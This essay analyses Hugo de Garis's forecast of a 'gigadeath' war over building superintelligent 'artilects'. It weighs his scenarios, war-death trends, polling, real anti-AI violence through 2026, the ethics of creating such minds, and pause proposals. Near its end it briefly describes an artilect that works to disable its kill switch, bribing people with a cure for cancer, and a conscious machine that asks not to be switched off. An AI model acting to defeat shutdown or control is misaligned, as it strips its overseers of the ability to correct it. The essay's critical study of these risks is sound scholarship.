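In the 2001 draft, de Garis's story begins with people buying robots that clean, teach and keep them company, and replacing them every few years with cleverer models. The owners joke at first about how limited the machines are, but after several upgrades they start to ask how smart the companies will let the robots get. Priests and local speakers take up the question, national politicians follow once it is popular, and parties form. The dispute then turns violent, with vigilante groups, sabotage, bodyguards for the leading researchers and the murder of company heads.

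Even then, he thought, most people would tolerate the machines as long as nobody got hurt. It would take an accident, such as a household robot poisoning its owners' drinks or soldier robots getting out of control, to turn people against them. The United Nations would then try to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Countries that depend on selling robots, and he suggested Japan, might refuse and face an embargo, but he expected every country to side with the Terrans eventually. Cosmists would lose their university posts, and governments would spy on them at home.

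De Garis calls his account speculation from this point on. In it, a few hundred Cosmists settle on an asteroid, posing as a mining company or a religious order, and build artilects in secret rooms. They also develop a weapon, perhaps tiny self-copying machines that would eat all the plants on Earth. When the Terrans find out, each side threatens to destroy the other, and eventually one side carries out its threat. If the Terrans win, a new generation of Cosmists tries again a few decades later. He thought there might be several such wars before the Cosmists won.

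In the 2008 paper, de Garis leaves out the asteroid. He expects a world government by mid-century and predicts that the Terrans will seize it in a coup to kill millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs in a global purge. But the Cosmists will have been following the Terrans' arguments and will have their own weapons ready, so they will strike back at once.

These are quite different wars, but de Garis wrote in the draft that the details didn't matter much to him, because many routes lead to gigadeath. He told Vice that he rejected the film plot of humans against machines, because people would become frightened before the machines became really smart. His forecast therefore depends on two claims about people: that the builders won't stop, and that their opponents will be frightened enough to kill.

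### Momentum and fear

De Garis expected brain-like computers to become the world's largest industry, with millions of people relying on it for their living. He had met the heads of large companies at the World Economic Forum in Davos and was struck by how big their egos were. He thought such men would make their products "warm and fuzzy" and say little about how intelligent later models might become.

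He considered the military pressure even stronger. By 2001 he had named the United States and China as the rivals in the race to build smarter soldier robots. Public alarm might slow commercial research, but he expected governments to respond by making their military research more secret. He also noticed that alarmed researchers resign and laboratories prefer recruits who are not alarmed, so the laboratories gradually fill with Cosmists. That seems right, and it could happen in a company as easily as in a weapons laboratory.

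This shows that stopping would be expensive, but not that it would be impossible. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. De Garis could reply that the Soviet Union signed a treaty against such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, which is the behaviour he feared.

Telling people that nobody can stop AI may make violence more likely. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports that such talk can create a sense of desperation. Someone who has accepted de Garis's argument about momentum may see little point in campaigning for a law to stop artilects.

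On the other side, the Terrans' main motive is fear of extermination, and de Garis has them argue from self-defence. They say a jury would sympathise with a man who shot a burglar for killing members of his family, and that the Cosmists endanger everyone's family. But the burglar has already started killing, whereas the Cosmists are taking a risk of unknown size. The Terrans answer that the uncertainty makes things worse, because nobody can predict a machine whose circuits evolved, so nobody can show that the risk is small. They argue that even a factory test might set off an intelligence explosion that people could no longer control.

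De Garis also thought that people have evolved to recoil from unfamiliar creatures, and that Terrans would dread both artilects and anyone who merged with them. His Terrans say this fear justifies a ban even if it is groundless, because it spoils the lives of billions of people. By that reasoning, any panic would justify a ban if it were widespread enough. The fear is also a poor basis for predicting a war. De Garis himself wrote that people are incredibly adaptable and would get used to smart machines, and many people now confide in chatbots.

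### Why a closing window rewards striking first

The Terrans can defeat the Cosmists only while artilects don't yet exist. A simple model shows when this would make an attack look worthwhile. Let e be the probability that artilects exterminate humanity if the Terrans do nothing, w the probability that an attack removes that danger, and d the share of humanity that the war kills. Doing nothing leaves, on average, a share 1 − e of humanity alive. Attacking leaves

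(1 − d)(1 − e + ew).

Suppose w is 0.8. If the Terrans expect to kill 10 million people out of 10 billion, d is 0.001, and attacking saves lives on average if e is above about 1 in 800. If they expect the war to kill half of humanity, e must be above 56 per cent.

So the attack is tempting mainly to people who underestimate how many it would kill. De Garis's Terrans plan to kill millions and end up in a war that kills billions, although he expected the prospect of gigadeath to be widely known by then. To justify attacking, Terrans who believed his forecast would need to be much surer that artilects would exterminate everyone. The exception is a Terran who cares more about the survival of the species than about the number of survivors. Such a person may prefer a terrible war that leaves some people alive to even a small risk of extinction, and de Garis describes the Terrans in roughly this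 way.

Time matters because w falls as the Cosmists arm themselves and their machines improve. The Terrans could wait to see whether negotiations succeed if an attack would work just as well in ten years, but if it will soon be hopeless, they have to decide now on whatever evidence they have. If the Cosmists respond by hiding and working faster, the Terrans have even less time in which an attack could succeed.

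Scholars of nuclear war know this problem well. The economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960 how two sides that would both prefer peace may attack because each fears the other is about to. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that a side whose power is growing can't convincingly promise not to use that power later. Cosmists would find it especially hard to make such a promise convincing, because they would also be promising on behalf of the artilects.

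But windows often close without a war. In the late 1940s some Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a nuclear arsenal, but their government refused. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that had not yet started up, killing eleven people, and no wider war followed. A Terran government could similarly destroy a computing centre without exterminating anyone. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of such sabotage could deter states from racing to build superhuman AI.

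The best way to remove the incentive to attack early is to ensure that the Terrans could still act later. If inspectors could see how much computing power each country was using and for what, the Terrans would have warning and wouldn't need to act on a suspicion. This works only as long as building an artilect requires large facilities, and de Garis worried that people would one day manage it in a basement. Dispersing the Cosmists so widely that no attack could succeed would also make attacking pointless, but it would give the Terrans a reason to attack before the dispersal was complete.

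### A line through three wars

De Garis supports the figure of billions with a graph of deaths in major wars. He gives 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, and continues the trend to the late twenty-first century.

The forecast depends on how one extends the trend in war deaths. If the Second World War killed 75 million people, a straight line from the Napoleonic Wars through it reaches only about 160 million deaths by 2090. The forecast reaches billions only if deaths keep multiplying at a constant rate. They rose 75-fold in about 130 years, or 3.3 per cent a year, and at that rate a major war in 2090 would kill 9.5 billion people, close to everyone alive.

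That curve depends heavily on its first point, which is probably too low. Historians usually estimate that the Napoleonic Wars killed 3 to 6 million people, including civilians. Raising that point from 1 million to 5 million deaths reduces the forecast for 2090 from 9.5 billion to about 1.6 billion. De Garis also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed at least 20 million people between 1850 and 1864, about as many as the First World War did half a century later.

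Some of the rise reflects population growth. By de Garis's figures, the Napoleonic Wars killed about 0.1 per cent of the people then alive, the First World War about 1 per cent and the Second about 3 per cent. That is still a steep increase, but it starts from the same doubtful Napoleonic figure, and it disappears if earlier wars are included. By some estimates, the Mongol conquests of the thirteenth century killed nearly a tenth of humanity.

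Statisticians have found no dependable upward trend. Lewis Fry Richardson, who pioneered the subject, showed that small wars are common and that enormous ones are rare, but much less rare than one might expect. Aaron Clauset confirmed this pattern in 2018 with data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. In his model, raising the minimum death toll tenfold makes wars only about 3.4 times as rare. He estimated a median wait of roughly 1,300 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, which implies about one chance in forty in any fifty-year period. The estimate is very uncertain, and it assumes that the future will resemble the past. One in forty is still a serious risk, but the estimate suggests that de Garis was wrong to call gigadeath the "characteristic" toll of a major war late this century.

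De Garis could make a stronger argument from weapons. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. A gigadeath war is therefore possible without nanotechnology or asteroids. But the two superpowers have had enough warheads for such a war since the 1960s and have not fought it, so the capacity to kill billions is weak evidence that a war will do so.

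### Who would vote for an artilect?

De Garis also thought the war would be bitter because people are so evenly divided. His evidence was the show of hands at his lectures, where the share of Cosmists ranged from about 40 to 60 per cent. He asked listeners whether they felt "personally" that humanity should build "these godlike massively intelligent machines" despite the risk, and they could answer only yes or no.

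He doesn't report how many audiences he asked or how many people voted. The voters had just heard him speak, and he admits to being a Cosmist at heart. He also didn't expect the even split to last. In the 2001 draft, he predicts that most people will side with the Terrans once the danger feels real, because fear is stronger than intellectual sympathy.

Representative polls have found far fewer Cosmists. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. About 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only about 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) also reports that 52 per cent of Americans worry about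 AI in general.

None of these questions matches de Garis's. Many people who want proof of safety first would presumably welcome a superhuman machine that had been proven safe. But de Garis denies that anyone could prove an artilect safe, so by his definitions they would have to oppose building one. His original guess, that one person in ten would be a Cosmist, now looks more accurate than the votes that replaced it. Such an uneven split might make a ban easier to pass and a war between equal camps less likely, though a small group that controls the machines doesn't need the support of half the population.

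### The forecast's record to December 2026

Several of de Garis's predictions in the 2001 draft came with dates.

| Prediction | Date he gave | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectuals debate artilects vigorously | 2000–2010 | Mostly a specialist subject until the 2020s |
| A brain-building industry thrives | 2020 | AI is a giant industry, but it owes little to brain science |
| American and Chinese planners worry about each other's military AI | About 2021 | Largely correct |
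| Molecular robots build things atom by atom | 2020–2030 | No such robots exist |
| Runaway growth in machine intelligence | Not for about 50 years | Too early to judge |
| The artilect war | Late in the century | Too early to judge |

De Garis's best prediction was the rivalry between the United States and China. In October 2022 the American government restricted sales of advanced chips to China, partly to hold back its military AI. But both countries are building AI, so a war between them over it would be about who gets it first, whereas de Garis predicted a war about whether anyone should have it.

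Violence came earlier than forecast. On 10 April 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set fire to a gate. Nobody was injured (Bloomberg, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026). Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan, who had allegedly gone on to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction" that also threatened Altman. The suspect pleaded not guilty. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that he returned to court in July, when the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing and more information came out about his mental health.

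If the allegations are true, the attacker closely fits de Garis's idea of a violent Terran, but most of the others do not. Fortune (2026) reported that four days before the attack on Altman, a gunman fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis councillor's home while the councillor and his eight-year-old son were inside, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The councillor had spoken in favour of a local data centre. Police called the shooting isolated, but Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026) places it among other attacks on technology, including the burning of driverless Waymo taxis. According to The Soufan Center (2026), hostile commentary on AI often concerns electricity prices, the environment and jobs.

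European saboteurs have given other reasons for their attacks. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes an arson attack in November 2025 on the building site of an AI campus at Meudon, France. The attackers justified it by accusing the operator of complicity in surveillance and war. In January 2026 an anarchist network cut power to 45,000 homes in Berlin to protest against fossil fuels and the energy that AI consumes. Lubrano thinks it would be misleading to call these attacks a coordinated campaign, but he sees the attackers converging on similar targets and expects them to escalate.

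The unrest continued through the summer. In June police foiled a plot to attack a martial-arts event at the White House with explosive drones. The accused group's grievances included data centres, according to the Miami Herald (2026). In September about ten people smashed windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). Dutch police arrested hundreds of people at a protest demanding a halt to new AI data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*).

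These events are weaker evidence for de Garis's forecast than they seem, because people attacked technology long before he made it. The Luddites smashed textile machines in England from 1811, and the government sent thousands of troops against them, but no civil war followed. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1996. Many new technologies seem to provoke sabotage, but wars over whether to have them are very hard to find.

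De Garis was right that the industry would need more protection. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, report that technology executives are reconsidering their personal security. Five days after the attack on Altman, a man slipped into the lobby of the AI company Anthropic and told a guard that one of its executives was going to be killed. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Emerge as Vulnerable Targets* (2026) reports that the FBI has increased its contact with data centre owners.

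He gave less thought to local officials, who are easier to reach. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* points out that an AI company may be far away, while the councillor who approved its data center lives nearby. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how local officials have received threats and police have arrested residents at public meetings.

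De Garis expected governments to spy on Cosmists, but so far the surveillance has been aimed at AI's critics. Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, found police searching social media for posts against AI data centres, and Krištopaitytė reports that Anthropic is building a system to track activists. But de Garis expected the spying on Cosmists to follow a worldwide ban, which hasn't happened.

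AI has become a political issue without producing Cosmist and Terran parties. American politicians of both main parties have introduced bills to regulate it, and Fortune notes that these include moratoriums on data centres in several states. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, backed a campaign fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. De Garis foresaw industry leaders making this kind of effort, but opposition has been more effective than his argument about economic momentum implies. According to Wilkins, it had put $130 billion of American data-centre investment under threat by mid-August 2026. Some of that investment may still go ahead, because companies can move a project to a more willing town.

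Governments have started to discuss and regulate AI, though nobody has imposed the limit on machine intelligence that de Garis predicted. In November 2023 the United States and China were among 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but it does not limit how large those models can be. In de Garis's story, a UN ban follows one or more serious accidents, but no accident has yet led to such a ban.

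De Garis wrote that the war's timing would depend on how quickly engineers built intelligent machines. He expected human-level machine intelligence to take many decades because researchers would first have to work out how the brain functions. Companies instead trained neural networks on huge amounts of text, and capable machines arrived much sooner than he had expected. If he was right about what would cause the war, it should come sooner too, so a defender who accepts his reasoning can't insist on waiting until the 2080s to judge the forecast.

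## The choice between refusing to build gods and risking billions of deaths

De Garis thought the question of whether to build artilects had a "binary answer", because humanity either builds them or does not. In the 2001 draft of *The Artilect War*, a Terran regards a Cosmist as a "speciecidal monster" because building artilects means accepting that they may wipe out humanity. A Cosmist regards the Terrans as "deicidal monsters" because deciding never to build artilects is what de Garis calls deicide, the killing of gods. If the two sides tried to settle the matter by force, he expected the war to kill billions.

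### A builder who raised the alarm

For about ten years de Garis presented both cases in his talks and took neither side. His friends called him a hypocrite for expecting everyone else to choose, so he chose, and described himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. He hoped people would remember him as the "father of the artificial brain" and was horrified that they might call him the "father of gigadeath". The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he wrote that he had lived for years with the consequences of genocide.

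Hugo de Garis warned people in public, but he was not quite "publicly Terran", because he announced his Cosmism in the same draft. He also admitted that he had picked the two names to favour the Cosmists, since "Terran" suggests someone who looks inward. Some of the people he warned told him that he deserved to be killed if he persisted, and he answered that they were among the first Terrans.

Critics often asked de Garis why he didn't stop working on artilects if they worried him so much. He replied that the research would go on without him, and that specialists see a danger decades before the public does and so owe the public a warning. He compared himself with the physicists who built nuclear weapons, too many of whom had qualms only after the bombs fell. He also thought humanity still had decades to decide.

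A person can work on something and warn where it leads without being a hypocrite. An engineer can help build a dam and still tell the people in the valley that nobody should fill it yet. But if de Garis was right about economic momentum, each year of his work made it harder for humanity to make the decision he wanted to leave to it.

De Garis also considered limiting his warning. When a reader worried that horror stories about robots might lead to a ban on de Garis's research, he called this good advice. He said he would "perhaps" tone his message down if public opinion became too negative, even though that would be a sign that the warning was starting to work.

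### Can anyone kill a god that never exists?

The word deicide implies a killing, but people who decline to build an artilect kill nobody, just as a couple who decide against a second child have not murdered one. The philosopher Jan Narveson (1967) made the general point about human beings, arguing that people who are never born are not a special kind of people. On his reading of utilitarianism, which judges acts by the happiness they produce, only an act's effects on others matter. If an act affects nobody, there is "no moral material to work on".

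Narveson later summarized this as "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005) calls this the intuition of neutrality, shares it, and thinks it is the most common view. Applied to artilects, it means that anyone who builds a conscious one has a reason to treat it well, but nobody has a reason to build one for its own sake. Benefits to existing people, such as a cure the artilect might discover, would still count as reasons to build it.

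Most people are not neutral about creating misery, however. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) defends the common view that there is a strong moral reason not to create a wretched life but no moral reason to create a life just because it would go well. One explanation is that a tormented artilect could complain about its life, but if nobody builds a happy artilect, no artilect exists to be deprived or to complain.

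Other philosophers think that creating happy people and preventing miserable ones should be treated alike. Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, finds that no defence of treating them differently succeeds, and concludes that adding happy people makes the world better in one way. He thinks people have about as much reason to fill the galaxy's planets with trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones. Carlsmith (2021), in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*, argues that creating someone who will live a wonderful life does something significant for that person.

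Neutrality also has a logical problem. Suppose a world without artilects is as good as the same world with one mildly contented artilect, and as good as the same world with that artilect ecstatic. The two worlds with the artilect must then be equally good. But the second seems better, because the artilect is much better off and nobody is worse off. So neutrality can't mean that worlds with and without artilects are equally good. Its defenders can say that a world without artilects is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to a world with them, which is consistent but gives little help to anyone who has to choose.

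The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason to think that something good can be lost without making anyone worse off. In his example, a government uses up its country's resources. The policy changes where people live and whom they meet, so after two centuries it has changed who is born. The people of that poorer future can't say they would have been better off under a more careful policy, because they would never have existed. Yet most people think the government has made the future worse. Narveson, looking back on his early papers, mentions Parfit's questions about such cases among his reasons for returning to the subject.

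A Cosmist can therefore call a future without artilects a loss, even though nobody suffers it. Parfit's example doesn't prove this, because it compares two inhabited futures and leaves open whether a future with fewer minds is worse than one with more.

Even if leaving artilects unbuilt is a real loss, it differs in kind from killing. Murder is wrong mainly because of what it does to the victim, who had a claim to go on living. More than eight billion living people have that claim and unbuilt artilects do not, so only one of de Garis's two insults describes a crime with victims, though both sound equally serious. Pummer claims only that adding happy lives improves the world in one way, and Carlsmith leaves open how to weigh a new life against other considerations. Neither view implies that anyone may kill people to make room for happier beings.

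### Gambling with other people's lives

In the 2001 draft, the Terrans also accuse the Cosmists of what de Garis calls "Cosmist inconsideration": "How dare you Cosmists risk the lives of the Terrans". In his 2008 paper, they call the Cosmists supremely selfish for endangering people who want no part in the experiment.

He had once made the same complaint. He recalled thinking, when Australia conscripted him for the Vietnam War, "How dare they force me to risk my life to defend their ideology!" The Australian government could at least say that an elected parliament had made the decision and that most conscripts would come home.

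People can't ask for everyone's agreement every time they take a risk. Drivers, for example, endanger pedestrians without consulting them. But pedestrians benefit from roads too, the danger to each of them is small, and an injured person can claim compensation. Building artilects differs in all three respects. In the strongest form of Cosmism, the main benefit is the existence of the artilects themselves. De Garis's Terrans point out that nobody can calculate the risk, and extermination would leave nobody to compensate.

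A patient with incurable cancer might accept some danger if an artilect were likely to find a cure. He can reasonably make that choice for himself, but he can't make it for the healthy children next door.

De Garis wanted humanity to decide, which presumably means some kind of vote. If the whole world split 60 to 40 in favor of building, as his most Cosmist audiences did, more than three billion people would face a danger they had rejected. Majorities sometimes expose minorities to great danger, for example by electing a government that goes to war, but most democracies do not let an ordinary majority decide everything. The survival of everyone in the minority seems as strong a candidate as any for protection from such a vote.

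Cosmists can object that a ban would be imposed on them without their agreement. This is true, but building godlike AI would impose a risk of billions of deaths, which is far worse. Under a ban, Cosmists would lose a project that matters enormously to some of them, but they would survive and could argue for lifting it.

### Loyalty to one's own species

The argument from consent explains why Cosmists may not gamble with other people's lives, but not why humans should put humanity first if something greater could replace it. De Garis's Terrans simply treat the survival of the species as non-negotiable. The moral philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar attitude in his late lecture "The Human Prejudice".

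He opposed the idea that favouring humans is a prejudice, which its critics call speciesism. The philosopher Peter Singer attacked speciesism in his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*. According to *Science and Speciesism*, the book drew on Henry Sidgwick's notion that one individual's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe. De Garis saw that Singer's subject was relevant to his own, and reported in his 2001 essay that he was trying to persuade Singer to write a book on "artilect ethics".

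Williams thought the universe has no point of view. In his summary of the lecture, reprinted in Man Without Qualities' *Bernard Williams* (2013), he traced the charge of prejudice to people trying to project human attitudes onto the universe. In his view, people can only start from what they care about and then consider who might belong with "us". A teaching outline, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, includes his example of a person trapped in a burning building. Knowing that a human being is inside already gives people a reason to help, and nobody first asks how intelligent the person is.

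This is also an answer to de Garis's valuation of one artilect at more than a trillion trillion people. If the universe values nothing, humans are neither important nor unimportant on a cosmic scale. They matter to one another regardless of how they compare with an asteroid-sized computer.

Williams imagined well-meaning, far-sighted aliens who conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. He thought one question would still remain, "Which side are you on?" Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes this question in a discussion of alien invasion. A human who agreed with the aliens would be something like a collaborator.

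But a white supremacist can ask the same question. People don't choose their species any more than they choose the colour of their skin, and loyalty to a group doesn't make what the group does right. According to *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams, the philosopher Julian Savulescu objected that Williams underestimated how much favouring one's own species resembles racism and sexism, and ignored the arbitrariness of species membership.

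Williams had already replied in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that animals cannot join in the argument about how humans and animals should live together, so the only question is how humans should treat them. He called racism a prejudice because it puts people who can join in the argument in the same position as animals.

That reply is persuasive about sheep but much less so about artilects, which could argue better than anyone. If a conscious artilect asked people not to switch it off, "you are not human" would be a poor answer. Williams's own question about who might belong with "us" would then be open. His defence therefore works best before any artilects exist, while everyone with a say in the decision is human.

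Loyalty to humanity also justifies less than the Terrans want. A father may rescue his own daughter from a fire before other children, but he may not push another child into the fire to save her. Similarly, loyalty to humanity can justify refusing to build a machine that might exterminate it, but it is a strange reason to kill millions of Cosmists, who are also human.

### Options between building and never building

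De Garis's binary answer leaves out when to build, what to build and under what conditions. He also treats both decisions as equally final, although the next generation could still build an artilect if people refuse to this year, while nobody can reverse extinction.

De Garis looked for ways out of the dilemma and discussed eight in the draft. In one, the Terrans stamp out the Cosmists quickly, and in another, Cosmism becomes so unpopular that it disappears. In several, the Cosmists escape into deep space, where their artilects fly away, die out or fall victim to older and stronger "super-artilects". He dismissed two of the eight because he thought the Terrans would never tolerate the risk. That is a prediction about politics, and it doesn't show that either outcome would be worse than a war. Terrans who insist on zero risk also have to count the risks of their own policy. By de Garis's account,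 enforcing a ban would require a police state and might still end in gigadeath.

Coexistence is the outcome he came closest to accepting. He called it "definitely a plausible scenario" that artilects would arrive gradually, people would get used to them, and the artilects would then leave the Earth to do other things. One reader encouraged him by pointing out that humans have evolved past apes without wanting to exterminate them. But every other species of great ape is endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests, even though hardly any of those people want the apes to die out.

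De Garis had little faith in a kill switch. If the artilect were spread across a network, people might have to destroy something like the whole internet to kill it, and millions would lose their livelihoods. An artilect that knew about the switch would also have a motive to get rid of it, and could bribe someone to help by offering a cure for cancer. These are good reasons not to rely on a switch alone, particularly if the machine is much cleverer than the people controlling it.

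Limiting what machines can do would avoid that situation. One correspondent asked why people could not stop just short of artilects and keep the useful tools. De Garis answered by listing the attractions of artilects, such as creating the next dominant species, but did not explain why stopping short would be impossible. He gave a better answer elsewhere in the draft, in an argument he called "creeping Cosmism". He argued that nearly every institution will want its computers "just a little smarter" to solve some problem, and no single improvement will seem worth forbidding.

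To resist this, governments would have to set a limit in advance and inspect one another. They do something similar with uranium. Most nuclear power stations run on fuel enriched to about 5 per cent, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent, and international inspectors monitor enrichment between those levels. The comparison is limited because nobody yet knows what the equivalent of 90 per cent would be for an intelligent machine.

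Many people would prefer to build artilects only once someone has shown that they are safe. De Garis's definition of an artilect rules this out, but a definition can't settle what engineers may learn about controlling powerful machines. He is right that certainty is out of reach, though people rarely demand it. Aviation regulators, for example, ask for evidence that crashes will be extremely rare, and much of that evidence comes from earlier crashes. The first artilect disaster might leave no chance to learn from it, so the evidence would have to come from weaker machines, and it is hard to know how well it would apply to stronger ones.

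### What waiting costs

In *Astronomical waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that avoiding extinction matters more than speed, even on the cosmic scale that might lead a Cosmist to see any delay as a disaster. He agreed that delay is a huge loss, because advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the accessible universe. By one of his more cautious estimates, about 10¹⁴ potential human lives are lost for each second that people put off settling it. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny share of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it.

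A short calculation shows how lopsided the comparison is. Let T be the number of years for which the universe can support such lives, and p the probability that civilisation survives to make use of them. Going ahead now gives an expected pT years. Waiting d years, and so raising the probability of survival by Δ, gives (p + Δ)(T − d). Waiting is better as long as

d < TΔ/(p + Δ).

If humanity's future could last a billion years and we have a 90% chance of reaching it, raising that chance by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to 11 million years. Bostrom put the figure at more than 10 million years. He concluded that utilitarians should maximise safety rather than the pace of technological development.

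People who care only about those already alive have more reason to hurry, since everyone now living may die during a long delay. Bostrom thought even they should accept a modified version of his conclusion.

Bostrom's argument doesn't transfer perfectly to de Garis, because Bostrom was counting human lives. Someone who holds the strongest form of Cosmism could regard artilects replacing humanity as a success, and should wait only if haste also endangers the artilects. It plainly could, since a war might destroy both sides, or the first artilect might exterminate humanity and then fail, with nobody left to build another.

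Cosmic stakes are therefore a poor reason to rush. Companies hurry mainly because of their rivals, as a recent delay at Anthropic illustrates. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a sequel to his September essay calling for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

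Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research, and committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of such waits using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers would continue using the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Gould and Bostock concluded that his proposals would not delay superintelligence that long.

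One company can make its own model safer by pausing, but its rivals would have to slow down too to give the world much more time. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Amodei, asked the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants to go much further. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

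De Garis's theory suggests a danger in going slowly. He called the years between the first signs of intelligence in machines and its runaway growth the "climbing time". If the climb took less than about five years, he thought, the debate would not have time to turn into an artilect war between the human camps, although humans might still have to fight the artilects and would lose. Ten years could be enough for the war between humans. By this reasoning, a long delay gives both camps time to arm. But a delay that the Terrans could verify would weaken their reason to strike first.

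## Enhancement and uploading as a third option

The choice de Garis poses between building artilects and refusing to build them assumes that artilects and people are different beings. Cyborgists want to become artilects themselves, and some argue that nobody would then have to choose between gods and people. In 2008 de Garis also gave them a simpler motive, that they want to experience growing cleverer themselves rather than watch artilects do it.

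Merging with machines might let individual people live on as something far greater than human, but it doesn't remove the choice between building godlike AI and protecting humanity. If somebody builds an artilect first, the merger comes too late. If some people merge and others refuse, those who refuse will live among beings they can't control. De Garis thought the idea naive because it would work only if everyone changed at the same rate.

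### Implants, replacement and scanning

The most familiar route is to add hardware to a working brain. In the 2001 draft, de Garis notes that a soldier with a wooden leg or a patient with a pacemaker is already part machine. He imagines doctors injecting a cubic millimetre of material that would assemble itself inside the skull and grow connections to the brain, and suggests that the first recipients might be "Mighty Mice". The recipient's own brain stays in place, so her survival isn't in question. But she must keep control of the implant, because a device that supplied wishes as well as calculations would be more like a separate agent in her head than a tool.

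Moravec described gradual replacement of the brain in *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who stays awake, measures a thin layer of brain cells and writes a program that imitates them. The patient can press a button to switch between the cells and the program. Once she notices no difference, the surgeon removes the cells and goes on to the next layer, until the skull is empty and her mind is running in a machine. Each program has to send the same signals at the same moments as the cells it replaces and imitate slower chemical changes, such as those that affect mood.

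Scanning would copy the whole brain into a computer at once, probably by slicing up a preserved brain. Engineers call the copy an emulation if it behaves as the original did. The scan would have to capture more than the wiring, because connections between neurons vary in strength and change with experience. In 1986 biologists published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and decades later they were still trying to reproduce the worm's behaviour from it. De Garis guessed in 2001 that scientists would scan human brains into computers within about 20 years, though they might need 50 or more to capture everything a brain does. He expected many people to choose scanning for the immortality alone.

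### Why Moravec and Kurzweil think humanity would continue

Moravec thought a person is a pattern, not a particular lump of matter. The body replaces most of its atoms over the years without the person dying, so he saw no reason a change of material should kill anyone if the pattern continues. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) compares a person to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks. He expects robots the size of blood cells to enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to computers outside. The biological part of each mind would stay much the same while the machine part kept growing. He thinks that by 2045 machine intelligence will be a billion times as powerful as all the human intelligence of 2005.

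Kurzweil still calls a mostly nonbiological civilisation human, because it would grow out of human minds and because he thinks going beyond limits is what humans do. He therefore accepts that biological thought will dwindle to almost nothing beside nonbiological thought. He and de Garis largely agree on how small a share biological thought will be, but they disagree about whether anyone would be lost in the change.

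The merger has an advantage over building an artilect from scratch. De Garis expected artilects to emerge from competitions between circuits, with no particular reason to care about people. A merged mind would start out as a person who already cared about family and colleagues, and if each step were small, that person could stop when they disliked the result.

But Kurzweil's idea of humanity is too broad. If whatever grows out of human minds and exceeds their limits counts as human, then an artilect that people designed would count too, even after it had exterminated them. To show that merging with machines saves anyone, he has to show that particular people survive it.

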